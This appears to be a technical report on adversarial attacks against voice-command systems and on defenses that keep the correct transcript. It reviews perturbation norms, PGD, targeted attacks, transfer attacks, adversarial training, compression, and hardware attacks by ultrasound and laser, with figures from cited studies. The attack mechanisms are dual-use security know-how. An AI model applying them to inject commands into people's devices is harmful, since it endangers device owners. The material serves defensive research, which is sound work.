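# Complete Defenses Against Unknown Adversarial Attacks on Voice-Command Systems

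## How voice commands are recognized and attacked

A voice-command system records speech, turns it into text or an intent, and acts on the result. Examples include smart speakers, phone assistants and the voice controls in many cars. Small, deliberate changes to a recording, some of them nearly inaudible, can make such a system act on words that nobody spoke. A complete defense is meant to keep the system's output correct during an attack, while a weaker defense only flags the attack. A survey by Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, concluded that defenders can harden these systems against certain forms of attack, but that comprehensive protection needs more sophisticated methods. Such protection is difficult because an attacker can choose a method the defender never prepared for.

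### From microphone to action

When someone says "turn off the kitchen light" to a smart speaker, the microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at regular intervals. For microphone speech, the converter commonly takes 16,000 measurements (samples) per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, according to *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a textbook chapter on how computers represent sound. Two seconds of speech thus become a list of 32,000 numbers, and both recognition and attacks work by doing arithmetic on that list.

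The speech recognizer is the model that turns the list into text. It usually starts by cutting the audio into short overlapping windows and computing how much energy each window has at different frequencies. Whisper, a public recognizer from OpenAI, takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. A neural network then maps the sequence of windows to words. Some networks, including Whisper's, produce the transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far. Others give each window a probability for every letter and for a blank, and a simple rule then merges repeats and drops the blanks. Finally, ordinary software matches the text to a command, and the light goes off.

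Speech recognition works very well in good conditions. The word error rate is around 2% for English read aloud, but 25.5% for dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

An attacker can intervene at any stage of the chain. Liu and colleagues describe imitated and replayed voices, malware in the operating system, and ultrasonic signals that exploit the microphone's electronics. Sometimes no tampering is needed. In 2017 a Burger King commercial activated viewers' Google Home speakers by saying the wake phrase and asking about a burger. The attacks most relevant to this report target the recognizer itself.

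### Counting the errors

The standard score for a recognizer is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with what the person really said and counts the differences:

$$\text{WER} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

Word error rate (WER) can understate serious failures in short commands because it gives every word equal weight. If a system transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn on the kitchen light", one word of five is wrong and the WER is 20%, but the light does the opposite of what the speaker wanted. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would like a metric that gives more weight to important words but have not agreed on one.

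Word error rate can exceed 100%. If a system transcribes "lights off" as "unlock the front door", it gets two words wrong and adds two more. That is four errors for two spoken words, or a rate of 200%.

### The attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake but a person would still judge it as before. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly defines it as a sample that stays close to the original by some distance measure but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker.

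The list of samples is $x$, the correct transcript is $y$, and the recognizer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small when the recognizer gives the correct transcript a high probability and large when it does not. Training lowers the loss, while the attacker looks for a list of changes $\delta$, one per sample, that raises it.

With no limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since the attacker could just swap in a different recording. So the problem needs a perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, which holds all the changes that the attacker is assumed able to make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image recognition, wrote the attack as

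$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The formula applies to speech almost unchanged. A speech recognizer outputs a long sequence rather than the single label an image classifier gives, so *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss over the whole transcript.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ is an assumption that the defender makes. Real attackers have no obligation to stay inside it.

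### How large is a change?

In most work, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change up to some maximum size, which can be measured in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single sample. The $\ell_1$ size is the sum of the absolute changes across all samples. The $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Since the power of a sound is the average of its squared samples, an $\ell_2$ limit amounts to a limit on the change's total energy.

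The table applies these definitions to one second of speech, scaled so that samples run from −1 to 1, with three different noises added.

| Added sound | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint hiss: every sample changes by 0.001 | 0.001 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Short buzz: samples change by 0.0032 for a tenth of a second | 0.0032 | 5.1 | 0.13 |
| Click: one sample changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

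An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.002 allows the hiss but not the buzz or the click. An $\ell_1$ limit of 1 allows only the click, because one loud sample adds little to a sum over 16,000 samples. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.2 allows the hiss and the buzz, which have the same energy, though the buzz concentrates it in a tenth of the time.

Speech researchers have used all three measures. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021) covers them and $\ell_0$, the number of altered samples, for speech and speaker recognition. *STAA-Net* (2024), on recognizing emotion in speech, bases its attack on $\ell_0$, changing only a few positions in the recording. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, chose $\ell_2$ because it lets the attack concentrate its changes in parts of the recording, where they are typically larger than under $\ell_\infty$.

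None of these numbers measures what a person hears. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, and the ear is much more sensitive at some frequencies than at others. *Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (2021) argues that audio researchers should not limit attacks by clipping samples at all. Szurley and Kolter's results partly support this objection. When they steered their attack toward masked frequencies, the added signal more than doubled in power relative to the speech, with the signal-to-noise ratio falling from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels. Yet the audio's quality score rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that tops out at 4.5. Software computed that score, so it only approximates listeners' judgments, but a larger change can evidently be less noticeable. A perturbation set defined by a norm will therefore exclude some changes that people would not notice and include some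 that they would.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search $\mathcal{S}$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio, which gives, for every sample, the direction in which a tiny change would raise the loss. It then moves all the samples a small step that way. If the total change has now grown past the limit, the method pulls it back to the nearest allowed change, and the cycle repeats. (Strictly this is ascent, since the loss goes up. The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.)

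Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attack pulls the change back by clipping it separately at each sample, as in *SoundBreak* (2026), an attack study that works on raw 16 kHz audio. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, Szurley and Kolter shrink the whole change by a common factor.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change in the set, because the loss has many separate peaks and a search that starts in the wrong place could end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small images by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several examples. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. These results may not hold for a speech recognizer with a long output sequence, since its loss is a different function.

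### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD needs gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model's weights. A white-box attacker has that access and knows everything else about the system. NIST observes that the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to submit audio and see the system's responses. NIST's gray-box category covers cases in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

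A black-box attacker can use the gradients of a surrogate model instead of the target's. The attacker finds or trains the surrogate, attacks it with full access, and then plays the resulting audio to the target, hoping it works there too. This can work very well for speech. Many organizations fine-tune a public recognizer, that is, train it further on their own data, and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues attacked the public originals without querying the private versions, then tried the same audio on the private versions. Across four recognizers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), the average word error rate of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

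Attacks do not always transfer that well. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), transferred attacks on models that remove background noise from speech caused only minor degradation and were far weaker than white-box attacks. Attacks on the recognizers probably transferred better partly because each fine-tuned model began as a copy of the surrogate that the attacker used. Keeping a system's weights secret protects it less if the model it was fine-tuned from is available for download.

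Attacks also differ in their goal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any wrong transcript and raises the loss on the correct one, as in the formula above. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a particular phrase $t$ and lowers $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$. An untargeted attack can make a voice assistant useless, while a targeted one can make it open a door. The distinction also affects how to read published scores. Szurley and Kolter compute WER against the attacker's phrase, so 0% means the attack succeeded completely, whereas Nafez and colleagues compute it against the words actually spoken, so 0% means the attack failed completely.

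### The first targeted attack on speech

Targeted attacks on speech recognizers looked hard at first. The best early method, Houdini, could only steer a recognizer toward phrases that sounded like the original, and other researchers had built hidden commands by synthesizing new audio from scratch. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that they could take any recording and make Mozilla's open implementation of the DeepSpeech recognizer transcribe it as any phrase they chose.

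Carlini and Wagner sought the quietest change to the audio that yields exactly the target phrase. Gradient methods can't optimize for an exact match directly because it is all-or-nothing, so they replaced that condition with a smooth loss that falls as the target phrase becomes more probable. They first solved this problem under a loose loudness limit, then tightened the limit until no solution remained.

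They tried to make the system transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong phrases, and every attempt produced exactly the chosen phrase. Comparing peak levels, the change to the audio averaged 31 decibels below the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its height. They likened this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Getting classical music transcribed as speech took a louder change, averaging 20 decibels below the music. Making speech disappear from the transcript was easiest, with a change more than 45 decibels below the speech.

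This first attack posed only a limited threat to a real kitchen speaker. It assumed white-box access and fed the file straight to the recognizer, and the altered audio stopped working when a loudspeaker played it across a room. Even a little random noise broke the basic version. Carlini and Wagner could rebuild the examples to survive such noise by making the added distortion about 10 decibels louder, or to survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. A defender who added that much noise to incoming audio would therefore have stopped the basic version but not the one rebuilt to survive noise. Later attacks also worked over loudspeakers. Liu and colleagues describe one that hid commands in songs and worked 96% of the time from a meter and a half away.

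Carlini and Wagner remarked that, to their knowledge, researchers had so far evaluated defenses against adversarial examples only on images.

### Training on the attacks

One of those image defenses became the standard starting point for speech as well. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that the training process itself generates. Mądry and colleagues express it by wrapping the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

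$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training recording $x$ with transcript $y$ that most increases the current model's loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over the data, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of examples, takes an ordinary training step on the altered inputs with their correct labels, and repeats the process with the updated model.

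The resulting network kept more than 89% accuracy on images of handwritten digits against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, it kept 46%. For speech, Nafez and colleagues found that standard adversarial training reduced the WER under their transferred attacks from 92.6% to 42.8%. This is a large improvement, but the transcripts are still poor. The adversarially trained models also did worse on clean audio, with a WER of 20.3% compared with 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

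If training could drive the inner maximum close to zero for every input, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ would fool the model. Mądry and colleagues rightly call this a guarantee, but PGD only estimates the maximum, so in practice training provides strong evidence of robustness rather than proof. Both the guarantee and the evidence cover only changes in $\mathcal{S}$. Training under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.002 exposes a recognizer to plenty of faint hiss but never to the click, so the objective doesn't penalize it for getting the click wrong.

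## What counts as a complete defense

A complete defense, such as adversarial training, aims to carry out the user's command despite an attack. Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and an attacker has tampered with the sound. A successful complete defense still turns the light off, while a successful detection-only defense raises an alarm or discards the recording and leaves the light on. Either result stops an attacker who wanted the front door open. But detection is little help against an attacker who only wanted to make the assistant useless, because the user's command isn't carried out whenever an attack is detected.

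### Where the terms come from

The terms "complete defense" and "detection only" come from image recognition. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) surveyed the defenses of the time and gave many of them one of these two labels. A complete defense aims to let the attacked network do its original job on adversarial examples, such as labeling altered photographs with acceptable accuracy. A detection-only defense flags adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. "Complete" describes how much of the job a defense attempts, so a complete defense can still perform badly.

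Akhtar and Mian first sorted defenses into three groups: those that change the training or the input, those that change the network itself, and those that attach an external model to an unchanged network. They gave one of the two labels only to defenses in the last two groups. Adversarial training and image compression were in the first group, so they got neither label.

A complete defense also did not have to modify the original network. In one example, the two had worked with Jian Liu to put extra trained layers in front of a fixed classifier to remove the attacker's pattern from the image. A separate detector examines what the layers removed, and if it finds signs of an attack, the classifier uses the repaired image.

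The line between complete and detection-only defenses was already unclear. MagNet, another image defense, rejects images that differ greatly from clean ones and repairs those that differ slightly. Akhtar and Mian classified it as detection only, although its repair step does what they require of a complete defense. A follow-up survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), groups defenses by whether they alter the model, alter the input or add an external module, usually a detector. It discusses defenses with mathematical guarantees separately.

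### The move to speech

Liu and colleagues applied the two labels to speech and audio in their 2023 survey. They cite the separate paper on the image-repairing layers but not the 2018 survey. Still, they almost certainly took the labels from the 2018 survey, since both surveys describe a complete defense as one that lets the target network "achieve its original goal". The table in the 2023 survey lists 43 works under detection only and 16 under complete defense, with one paper in both groups.

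Speech researchers have already evaluated defense and detection separately. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), Yang, Li and colleagues scored "defense" methods by how well they recovered the words actually spoken, and "detection" methods by how well they distinguished attacked recordings from clean ones.

Liu and colleagues define a complete defense in two ways that don't quite match. In their threat model, a complete defense detects the attack and disables it "by reducing its effectiveness". In their chapter on defenses, it modifies the original model setup so that the system gives the correct output. Adversarial training fits the second definition but not the first, because it makes the recognizer harder to fool without detecting anything. The definitions also set different standards, since an attack can lose much of its effect and still leave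 the transcript wrong.

Their warning follows the second definition: "When unknown attacks arrive, the modified system may fail." A paragraph later they put it more strongly, writing that most complete defenses work only for known attacks and that the modified model "may crash" under unknown ones. (They presumably mean that it gives wrong output, not that the software stops running.)

They also complain that complete defenses only lower an attack's effect to some extent, while detectors usually reach 90% accuracy or more. The comparison is uneven because a complete defense has to recover the whole sentence, while a detector only has to answer a yes-or-no question. On an even mix of clean and attacked recordings, a coin flip would get half of those answers right.

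### The survey's classes of complete defense

The hardware class comes from *DolphinAtack* (2017), a study of ultrasonic commands. The paper proposed better microphones and a circuit to cancel the hidden signal, but tested neither.

Access control works in the operating system. *AuDroid* (2016) describes an Android extension that leaves the speech recognizer unchanged and decides which programs may send sound to the phone's speaker or receive it from the microphone. If malware tries to play a command through the speaker for the voice assistant to hear, the extension can block the connection or ask the owner. Its developers evaluated it in six attack scenarios with 17 widely used apps.

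Liu and colleagues use the term "modified input data" for a class of defenses that includes adversarial training and a method by Mendes and Hogan. The Mendes and Hogan method adds random noise to incoming audio, scaled so that the speech masks it, and involves no training on attacks. The other defenses listed for voice-command systems are network changes and compression.

Another group of methods protects people from speech recognizers by trying to make the recognizers' output wrong. One example is a wearable jammer that emits ultrasound so that voice assistants can't overhear a conversation. These methods may be useful, but they are not complete defenses in any sense relevant to the warning.

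### A detector filed as a network change

Under network changes, Liu and colleagues describe only one example, a check that Yang and colleagues based on how speech unfolds over time. The system transcribes the whole recording, then transcribes the first half on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two nearly agree for ordinary speech, and a large mismatch marks the recording as suspicious. One clean recording came out as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack had turned the full transcript into "hey google", the first half came out as "he is".

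The check doesn't change the network, needs no retraining, and works with any recognizer. It can't recover what the person said, since neither "hey google" nor "he is" preserves the original sentence. Yang and colleagues call it a detection method. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on audio perception, puts it under output moderation, which fits better.

The check did well as a detector. Yang and colleagues measured the chance that it would rank a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it scored 0.930 on one speech collection and 0.936 on another. The score fell to 0.607 when the attacker knew where the check would split the recording and optimized the attack for the half and the whole together. Picking the split at random raised it to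 0.889.

The table in the 2023 survey has at least one more doubtful entry. The defenses it lists as complete include a poster by Kwon, Yoon and Park whose title begins "Detecting Audio Adversarial Example".

### Compression without a new recognizer

Compression raises the opposite problem because it tries to recover the right words but can be used without changing the recognizer. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) compressed attacked recordings with MP3 or AMR, a speech format, before giving them to DeepSpeech. Both formats discard detail that people are unlikely to hear, where attackers tend to hide changes. The researchers attacked each of 100 recordings with five target phrases.

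| Defense | WER, clean audio | WER, attacked audio | Attacks that produced the target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

No target phrase survived the defense, so the attacker's success rate was zero, but the user still got a poor transcript. With AMR, the better of the two under attack, the word error rate was 66.6%, compared with 36.9% for clean audio with no defense. This supports the complaint that complete defenses only reduce an attack's effect, and it shows why the attacker's success rate can't be the only test of a complete defense. The attack in this experiment also didn't account for the compression, and an attack that does is harder to defend against.

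Compression can also involve a new recognizer. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) reports tests on four recognizers, one trained on uncompressed audio and three on audio at different MP3 compression levels. So whether compression "modifies the model" in the narrow sense depends on how the defender sets it up.

Liu and colleagues make this harder to sort out. In their section on complete defenses, just after defining them by modification, they praise "this type of defense" as easy to implement because it requires no changes and no retraining. They probably meant detectors, since their own table lists all three papers cited in the passage as detection only, and they write in the next sentence that detection-only defenses "also" have weaknesses.

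### A working definition

A definition based on purpose handles these cases better than one based on which part the defender changes:

A complete defense is any change to the steps between the microphone and the action that aims to make an attacked system do what it would have done without the attack. A detection-only defense aims only to recognize attacked input, so that the system can refuse it or raise an alarm.

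Compression is therefore a complete defense, but the half-recording check is not. MagNet combines both approaches by repairing some inputs and rejecting others. The "modified model" in the warning means the whole defended system, even when that is an unchanged recognizer with a compressor in front of it.

The words "aims to" matter because, if a defense had to succeed to count as complete, a complete defense could never fail and the warning would contradict itself.

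When no user has made a request, a detector that refuses the attacker's command works as well as a defense that restores the correct behavior. In access control, for example, if malware plays "unlock the front door" in an empty kitchen, the system would have done nothing without the attack, so refusing the command fully restores the correct behavior. The two defenses produce different results when an attacker alters a real person's request, because refusing the altered command leaves the original request unfulfilled.

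For speech, the natural measure of how far a complete defense falls short is

$$\text{remaining error} = \text{WER}_{\text{defended, attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{undefended, clean}}$$

In Das and colleagues' tests, the remaining error is 29.7 percentage points with AMR and 41.1 with MP3, compared with 91.8 for the undefended system under the same attack. The measure includes any damage the defense does to clean speech, and AMR adds 11.9 points that way. Each remaining error is measured against a particular attack, so a single figure is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a different one.

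### What supports the warning

In their 2023 survey, Liu and colleagues warn that a modified system may fail under an unknown attack and that most complete defenses work only for known attacks. They state this warning twice, without a citation either time, and offer almost no evidence for it. A single example would prove the first claim. The second claim is stronger, and supporting it would require testing many defenses against attacks their designers had not prepared for. Liu and colleagues describe no such test for any complete defense.

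They do repeat the point when they discuss particular classes. They write that the proposed hardware changes may not stop stronger ultrasonic attacks, but they give no measurement. They also say that access control does not protect against adversarial examples. This is true by design, because access control limits which programs may use the microphone and does not make the recognizer harder to fool. We can infer little from this about whether a recognizer hardened against one adversarial example will resist another.

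Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training defends well against known attacks, but that an unknown adversarial example may still deceive the system. They cite *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) for an average reduction of 14.1% in word error rate.

The experiment behind that figure included no attacks at test time. Sun and colleagues trained on each small batch of data twice, first unaltered and then with its sound features changed by a single-step method related to projected gradient descent. They tested on Aurora-4, a collection of newspaper sentences read aloud, with simulated noise and recordings from different microphones.

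| Test speech | WER, ordinary training | WER, with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noisy | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Clean, different microphone | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noisy, different microphone | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| Average | 11.05% | 9.49% |

The 14.1% is the relative fall in the average, from 11.05% to 9.49%. Six of every seven test recordings had added noise, so the average mostly reflects performance on noisy speech. The new training made the recognizer slightly worse on clean speech.

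Sun and colleagues stated that their aim was robustness to natural data. In a further experiment, they used a network trained on clean speech to guide the training of a second network on noisy speech, which gave a WER of 9.70%. Adding random changes of the same size per feature lowered it only to 9.48%, while adding adversarial ones lowered it to 8.50%. Training on a model's weak spots can evidently help it cope with noise that wasn't designed to fool it. But the experiment doesn't show that the recognizer resists a known attack or that an unknown one defeats it.

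Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) write in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* that adversarial training typically improves robustness only within the range of changes seen in training. But they offer this as background, and their own experiments concern compression.

Even an experiment with unknown attacks would need a standard for failure. A defended recognizer might make more errors under an unknown attack than under a known one, but still far fewer than an undefended recognizer. It might also do no better than an undefended one, or do worse. The 2023 survey doesn't specify which of these outcomes counts as failure. The clearest test on unknown attacks it describes is a 2019 contest for fake-voice detectors, which were trained on the output of six speech-generating systems and then tested on the output of eleven others.

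## What makes an attack unknown

An attack is unknown to a defense if it played no part in building that defense. The label therefore depends on the defense and on the date. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, a study of image recognition, build this into their notation. They give every attack $P$ a time $T(P)$ at which the defender discovers it, and they define the defender's knowledge set at time $t$ as

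$$K(t) = \{P \mid T(P) \le t\}$$

In 2018, a smart speaker maker could hardly have planned for voice commands sent by laser, because researchers first made that attack public in November 2019. By 2020, any attentive maker would have known about it, but that knowledge alone did not protect the speakers already in people's homes.

### Five ways to be new

If a recognizer was trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.002, an attack on it can be new in at least five ways.

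| What is new | Example | Inside the perturbation set? |
|---|---|---|
| Search method | A different algorithm finds a hiss of the allowed size | Yes |
| Surrogate | The attacker computes the hiss on a different model | Yes |
| Size | The hiss reaches 0.004 | No |
| Kind of change | The timing or pitch of the speech shifts slightly | No |
| Entry point | A laser makes the microphone register a command | No |

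The last column matters because fully successful adversarial training would stop every change in the set, no matter how an attacker searched for it or whose gradients the attacker used. If a recognizer resists PGD but fails against another algorithm at the same size, it was never robust inside its own set, and PGD had missed the weak points. A recognizer that accepts commands injected by laser may still be as robust as its maker claimed, because the laser attack falls outside the set.

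Swapping the attack's search method is an easy way to test a defense. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a study of image classifiers that keep adapting while in use, replaced PGD with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, at the same size limit. The defense remained effective on the one image collection used in that test.

A new surrogate can make an attack weaker. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tried to transfer gradient-based attacks between speech recognizers and almost always failed. The attacks failed to transfer even between two copies of one design trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed. The researchers attributed this to small random variations in how graphics processors calculate, which leave the copies with different weaknesses.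 However, they expected attacks to transfer from a public model to a version fine-tuned from it, and the results of Nafez and colleagues support this. So a test that uses an unrelated surrogate may make a speech defense look stronger than it is. Image researchers have found transfer easier. *USAD* (2026) tested an image detector on attacks computed with four networks, three of them different from the detector's own, and reports strong detection for all four.

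An attack can also be unknown because its strength differs from what the defender expected. The image classifier in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) takes the expected attack strength as an extra input. When the real strength differed from the expected one, it still outperformed classifiers trained for the expected strength alone. But no defense can work at every strength, because once the noise drowns out the speech, a listener can't transcribe it either, and the recording is no longer an adversarial example.

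A different kind of change can be very large by the defender's measure but barely audible. Delaying a 500 Hz tone of amplitude 0.5 by a thousandth of a second shifts it by half a cycle, so every peak lands where a trough was. The largest change to a sample is then 1.0, which is 500 times the recognizer's limit, yet nobody would hear the difference. A plain delay shouldn't fool a recognizer, but small shifts in the timing or pitch of speech also cause large changes to the samples, and the limit excludes nearly all such shifts.

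Other attacks exploit the step that turns audio into features, the summary numbers that the network receives. Abdullah and colleagues call these signal-processing attacks. Some produce a recording that sounds like noise to a person but has almost the same features as a spoken command. The review argues that adversarial training against these attacks may reduce accuracy without adding any robustness. If two recordings have nearly identical features, adjusting the network's weights will hardly help it tell them apart.

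Results for one sense of "unknown" may be a poor guide to another. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four programs that look for attacks in network traffic. Their detection rates were 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points higher for altered versions of familiar attacks than for whole families of attack left out of their training. Those figures don't carry over to speech, but a speech evaluation that only varies a familiar attack could miss a similar gap.

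Image researchers have not agreed on a definition either. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) note that some papers use "unforeseen" for attacks stronger than those in training and others for any attack absent from training. They chose a strict definition, in which the attacker's set $T$ must contain everything in the defender's set $S$ and something more. This excludes many pairs of attacks, such as those under the earlier $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ limits, each of which allows a sound that the other forbids. The definition can still cover such a pair if the attacker may use either set. The 2025 analysis by Dai and colleagues drops the requirement that $T$ contain $S$.

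### Unknown and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack to beat it. Whether an attack is unknown depends instead on what the defender knows, so an adaptive attack can still be of a familiar kind. For example, the attacker who beat Yang and colleagues' half-recording check used a familiar kind of attack, along with knowledge of where the check would split the recording. An unknown attack also need not be adaptive, since someone aiming a laser at a smart speaker may know nothing about its defenses.

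A defense can pass a test with an unknown attack and still do badly against an adaptive one. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* reports that the image defense that resisted AutoAttack kept only a small part of its advantage once the attack took the defense into account. The later section on cleaning audio before recognition explains how adaptive attacks work.

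### Two measures of the damage

The generalization gap is the extra error that a defended system makes under an unknown attack:

$$\text{gap} = \text{WER}_{\text{defended, unknown}} - \text{WER}_{\text{defended, known}}$$

Dai and colleagues gave a more careful version in 2022. Let $L_S(f)$ be the expected loss of a model $f$ when the attacker makes the worst change in $S$, let $L_T(f)$ be the same for $T$, and let $\hat{L}_S(f)$ be the average loss that the defender measured on a finite set of examples. Then

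$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big]$$

The difference $L_T - L_S$ comes from the change of attack, and $L_S - \hat{L}_S$ comes from judging all speech by a limited sample. Researchers can largely isolate the effect of changing the attack by running both attacks on the same fresh recordings.

A small gap can hide a useless defense. A compressor that garbles everything might produce a word error rate of 90% on clean speech, under known attacks and under unknown ones. Its gap would be zero. A second measure exposes it, the share of attack-caused error that the defense removes:

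$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{undefended, attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{defended, attacked}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{undefended, attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{undefended, clean}}}$$

The share is 68% (62.1 of 91.8 points) for AMR compression in Das and colleagues' experiment, and 65% (49.8 of 76.2 points) for standard adversarial training in Nafez and colleagues' experiment. If an attack also pushed the undefended system to 90%, the garbling compressor would score zero.

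Both measures need a clean-audio baseline. Without the undefended system's clean score, its ordinary errors would be attributed to the attack, making the defense look worse than it is. The garbling compressor also causes errors of its own, which show up in the defended system's clean score.

The attacks also need comparable strength, as these invented figures show.

| | Clean | Known attack | Mild unknown attack | Strong unknown attack |
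|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER, undefended | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| WER, defended | 15% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Gap | | | 10 points | 40 points |
| Share removed | | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The defense removes a quarter of the damage from both the mild and the strong attack, compared with three quarters for the known attack. The gap alone would suggest that it works well against the mild attack and badly against the strong one. The share of damage removed can also depend on an attack's strength, since a defense might stop a weak attack entirely and a strong one not at all. The share is also unstable when an attack does little harm. If an attack raises the undefended system's error rate only from 10% to 14%, and the defended system's error rate under that attack is 16%, the share removed is −50%.

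Matching the strength of two hisses is easy, but a hiss and a shift in timing have no common scale. Listening studies might provide one, but Abdullah and colleagues note that existing studies leave out factors such as age and first language. A workable compromise is to match attacks by the damage they do to the undefended system, as the table does for the known and strong unknown attacks.

Neither measure defines how much error counts as failure. Dai and colleagues (2025) have the defender set a strict error limit for attacks known for some time and a looser one that applies as soon as a new attack becomes known. The deployed system must meet the looser limit before anyone has time to retrain it.

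### Speech made from ultrasound

Attacks through a new entry point are the hardest to fit into this scheme. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made phones, smart speakers and a car respond to commands broadcast as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices and seven recognition systems they tried.

Devices that record sound normally contain a low-pass filter, a circuit that removes frequencies above the range of hearing. Ultrasound should therefore never reach the recognizer. But the signal passes through the microphone and an amplifier before it reaches the filter, and these components distort it slightly. Zhang and colleagues model the distortion as a squared term added to the normal output:

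$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\,s_{\text{in}}(t)^2$$

Squaring a sound that contains two tones creates new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies. Two ultrasonic tones 400 Hz apart, for example, produce a 400 Hz tone, which is within the range of speech. An attacker can choose the ultrasound so that these difference tones form a spoken command. The filter then removes the ultrasound and lets the command through.

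The result depended heavily on the hardware. Devices from one manufacturer, all running Siri, differed greatly in how easily they responded.

The paper's two hardware proposals, a microphone that doesn't pick up ultrasound and a circuit that cancels the hidden command, both work ahead of the low-pass filter. According to the paper, the iPhone 6 Plus microphone already resisted the attack well. The circuit would detect ultrasound carrying speech, recover that speech and subtract it from the recording. A real user's voice has no matching ultrasound, so it should remain in the recording. In principle, the circuit is a complete defense because it could remove the attack and keep a command spoken at the same moment.

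The researchers trained a software detector on ten recordings, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly. But every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", and a detector that is wrong one time in six would still classify all 14 test recordings correctly about 8% of the time.

### Speech made from light

A laser gets past both hardware proposals. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that microphones respond to light as if it were sound. If the brightness of a beam follows the waveform of a spoken command, the microphone's voltage does too. The researchers controlled smart speakers from up to 110 meters away, and in one test from a separate building through a closed double-pane window.

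Light can produce a false sound signal through two parts of a microphone. When it hits the chip inside, it generates a current that the circuitry treats as sound. In tests, covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped that signal, but light aimed at the diaphragm, the thin membrane that moves with sound, still produced one, possibly by making the membrane vibrate.

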